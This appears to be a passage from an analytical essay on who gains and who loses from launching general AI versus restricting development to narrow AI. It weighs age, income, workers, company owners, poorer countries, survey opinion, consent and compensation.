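In rich countries, the yearly chance of death is roughly 0.1% at age 30 and doubles about every eight years. At those rates, if narrow medicine cured ageing 20 years later than general AI would have, about 95% of today's 30-year-olds, half of 60-year-olds and 2% of 80-year-olds would live to see the cure.

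A temporary ban splits age groups in the same way. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Binder's stopping rule is 16 years for the 30-year-old, three years for the 60-year-old and zero for the 80-year-old. The best wait is also zero for a young person with a fatal illness.

This conflict of interest exists only if general AI would bring treatments quickly. If a cure took ten years of trials after the launch, only 30% of the 80-year-olds would live to receive it.

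Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and the sick have less time to wait for better odds. He concludes that giving priority to the worst-off shortens the best delay. Suppose nine-tenths of a population are 30 and one-tenth are 80, and a successful launch is worth the same to everyone. With equal weights, the best delay in the example above is about nine and a half years. If each 80-year-old counts three times as much as each 30-year-old, it falls to about a year and a half.

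The argument depends on whether the worst off are the old, who have the fewest years left, or the young, who have lived the fewest. Bostrom rejects years lived as the measure. He gives the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment, of which there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived for less time.

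He also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view the old have little at stake, while a failed launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan, so the best delay is much longer. In the example, it is 16 years if the 80-year-olds do not count.

Bostrom replies that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which general AI could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it also implies that these patients rate their present lives at least 92% as good as life in excellent health. That weakens his claim that sick people should gamble for a better quality of life.

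### The poor and the rich

In Jones's model, the value of a year of life rises with income, so poorer people rationally accept more risk for the same rate of growth. At γ = 2 the value, measured in years of a person's own consumption, is

v(c) = 7c − 1

where c is consumption as a multiple of the US average of $40,000. Using the AI is worthwhile while v(c) is below the ratio of growth to yearly risk. The table applies this to three people. The last two columns show the one-time risk each should accept for a permanent doubling of income, first if income would otherwise stay flat, and then if narrow AI would raise it by 40%.

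| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Highest yearly risk for 10% growth | Highest one-time risk, no narrow AI | Highest one-time risk, with narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4.0% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

If general AI carried a 5% risk and a narrow-only rule removed all of it, the rule would leave the first person worse off and the other two better off.

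The direction of this result is more certain than its size. With log utility (γ = 1), the acceptable yearly risk ranges only from 1.9% for the poorest of the three to 1.5% for the richest. At γ = 2, the formula also gives implausible values for most of the world's poor, because it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption for anyone living on less than about $11,400. Jones notes that this makes little sense, since people would give up their consumption to be alive to consume. A γ of 1.14, which fits a survival level of about $500 a year, avoids this problem, and someone living on $2,000 a year would then accept a yearly risk of 6.7%, four times the limit for the average American.

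All of these figures depend on growth reaching everyone equally. If general AI raised the income of the person on $20,000 by only 1.9% a year and the income of the person on $80,000 by 10%, both should accept the same risk. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, notes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the poorer half of American households own less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth own 59%. Most people would therefore share in the growth mainly through their wages, lower prices or public spending.

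### Workers

The share of US income that goes to workers is at a record low, but the decline started decades before ChatGPT and most of it came before general AI, so a rule allowing only narrow AI would not reverse it. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 60–65% from the Second World War until early this century. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. On a different measure, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

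There is better evidence that AI is affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and pay had barely changed. The researchers caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

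A narrow-only rule is a blunt way to protect these workers. Job losses are concentrated where AI replaces human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where it assists people. Because the rule only separates narrow from general systems, it would still allow specialised automation that replaces workers. A strict rule would also withdraw useful help. In one experiment that Barr describes, general AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and helped the weakest writers most.

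The rule would also give up growth, and workers' total pay depends on the size of the economy as well as their share of it. Under the economists' growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey, workers as a group would earn more after 20 years of rapid AI progress than after 20 years of slow progress, unless their share fell from about 53% to below 39%, a slightly bigger fall than the decline since 1960. In Sytsma's simulations, the economy with agents is so much larger that the share would have to fall below about 15% for workers to earn less.

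Pay could fall if agents can do nearly all human work, since nobody would pay a person much more than it costs to run an agent. Total pay also doesn't show how individual workers fare. A 24-year-old who cannot find a first job gains nothing when experienced workers earn more. Workers who are easy to replace also lose bargaining power, which the growth figures don't measure. A narrow-only rule would probably protect the bargaining power of people whose jobs require general ability, but whether it would raise their incomes is very uncertain.

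### Owners of AI companies

Owners of the leading AI companies would lose the most money under a narrow-only rule, yet in the models they seem to have the least to gain from taking the risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the US average should accept a risk of at most 1.4%, even in exchange for infinite income. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of roughly 10–25% and are still developing the technology.

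The owners may accept the risk because they expect much longer lives as well as more money, or because they believe rivals would build general AI anyway, so stopping would barely lower the risk. Bostrom adds that some people may want the glory, profit or influence. None of these motives gives anyone else a reason to accept the same risk.

How much other people gain depends partly on competition between AI companies. Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that small firms use to grow, and another in which a few companies dominate because their scale gives them better models, which help them build the next ones. Narrow systems often need much less computing power, so a narrow-only rule might reduce this concentration. But it could protect established companies if permits for specialised systems were expensive.

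### Countries without frontier developers, and future generations

Countries that do not build general AI face the same danger of extinction as those that do, but are less assured of sharing in the benefits. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, warns that such countries risk being left behind without large investments in skills and infrastructure.

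Poor countries could still gain a great deal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thinks AI might provide new medicines and make existing health programmes more efficient. It also warns that automation could close off labour-intensive manufacturing, the most reliable way poor countries have caught up with rich ones. The United Nations University argues that this is already happening as robots replace low-cost labour.

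If AI were restricted to narrow systems, poor countries could still get many of the medicines that AI might help develop. But the restriction would do little to protect their chance to grow through manufacturing, because factory robots are also narrow systems. It would also deprive them of general AI tutoring and medical advice, which might be worth most where teachers and doctors are scarce. The net effect on poor countries is therefore unclear and probably varies widely between them.

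However much moral weight they deserve, future generations gain from almost any delay that makes extinction less likely, but they could lose from a permanent ban.

### What people say they want

Surveys show almost the reverse of the pattern in the models. Older people are often the most worried about AI, though the models imply they should be the keenest to launch it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 73% of US voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Poorer people are also more worried about losing jobs to AI, though the models imply they should accept more risk for growth. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of those with household incomes under $50,000 had this worry, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

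Which age group is more cautious about AI depends on the question. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour slower development when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China. In a later poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters over 65 were more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. Part of the reason may be that older Americans care more about national leadership. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 56% of older Americans thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI, against 26% of adults under 30.

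In an Economist/YouGov poll, young adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to bring gains for everyone, but also more likely to fear that it would replace jobs they depend on (YouGov, 2026). Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated wishes can differ from their modelled interests. They may disagree with the model about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and they may care about relatives or later generations. They may also misjudge their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable.

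The answers also depend on the questions, most of which are about AI as people know it and its effects on jobs and daily life. None asks whether someone would risk death for a cure for ageing. Beliefs about who will gain could also explain much of the difference in answers between income groups. A poor person who expects all the growth to go to shareholders should accept no risk, even in Jones's model.

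No survey here covers a narrow-only rule, and answers to the closest questions show mixed support. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That question left out drawbacks such as slower medical progress, which makes it easier to agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development.

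These surveys cover only Americans, so they cannot show what risk people in Nigeria or Bangladesh would accept. Many Americans doubt the gains will spread. When Pew asked, 51% said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% said it would narrow it.

### Consent

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or laboratory heads would take the gamble on everyone's behalf. Most of the people at risk live in countries with no say in the decision. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University find that developing countries also have little power to set the agenda in international talks on AI.

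A ban raises the same problem of consent. A treaty led by the United States and China could deny a dying patient in a third country a treatment she would gladly have risked her life for. Häggström's demand for the consent of a solid majority of humanity would therefore apply to a long ban as well as to a launch. However, a country can later leave a treaty that harms it, and others can compensate it for what it lost, while neither is possible after extinction. This is a reason to require broader consent for a launch than for a temporary ban. The reason is weaker when the ban is permanent, and neither remedy helps people who die during a temporary one.

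### Whether the winners could repay the losers

Compensation could turn some opponents of a narrow-only rule into supporters. Suppose the people on $20,000 and $80,000 in the table face a 5% risk that the rule would remove entirely. At γ = 2, the poorer person would need about $2,800 a year on top of what narrow AI provides to be as well off as with general AI. The richer person could give up as much as $44,000 a year and still prefer the rule, so a transfer between them could leave both better off than with general AI. With log utility, the transfer would fall slightly short, because the poorer person needs about $1,600 and the richer one would give up only $1,400.

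Governments would find such payments much harder to arrange across borders than within them. Scoop's *Economists Urge Action To Prevent 'AI Poverty Traps'* quotes economists who propose grants, loans and an international tax regime that would let countries collect revenue from AI-driven activity. They also warn that foreign aid has often failed to produce lasting growth, partly because it can create dependency. A rule allowing only narrow AI would reduce the profits that such a tax could draw on.

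Shared narrow tools may be easier to provide because copying software costs very little. Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* describes the World Bank's work on "small AI" and AI weather forecasts. On the panel it covers, economist Michael Kremer said that innovation funds could pay for useful tools that private companies would not develop. Many of the countries that need these tools lack reliable electricity and internet connections, so the tools would have to come with other investment.

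Neither money nor software can compensate people who die waiting for better treatments. For the old and the sick, the only real compensation would be faster medical progress with narrow AI, including quicker trials and wider access to existing treatments. Displaced workers and poor countries could receive payments over many years, but an 80-year-old would need the medicine within about a decade.
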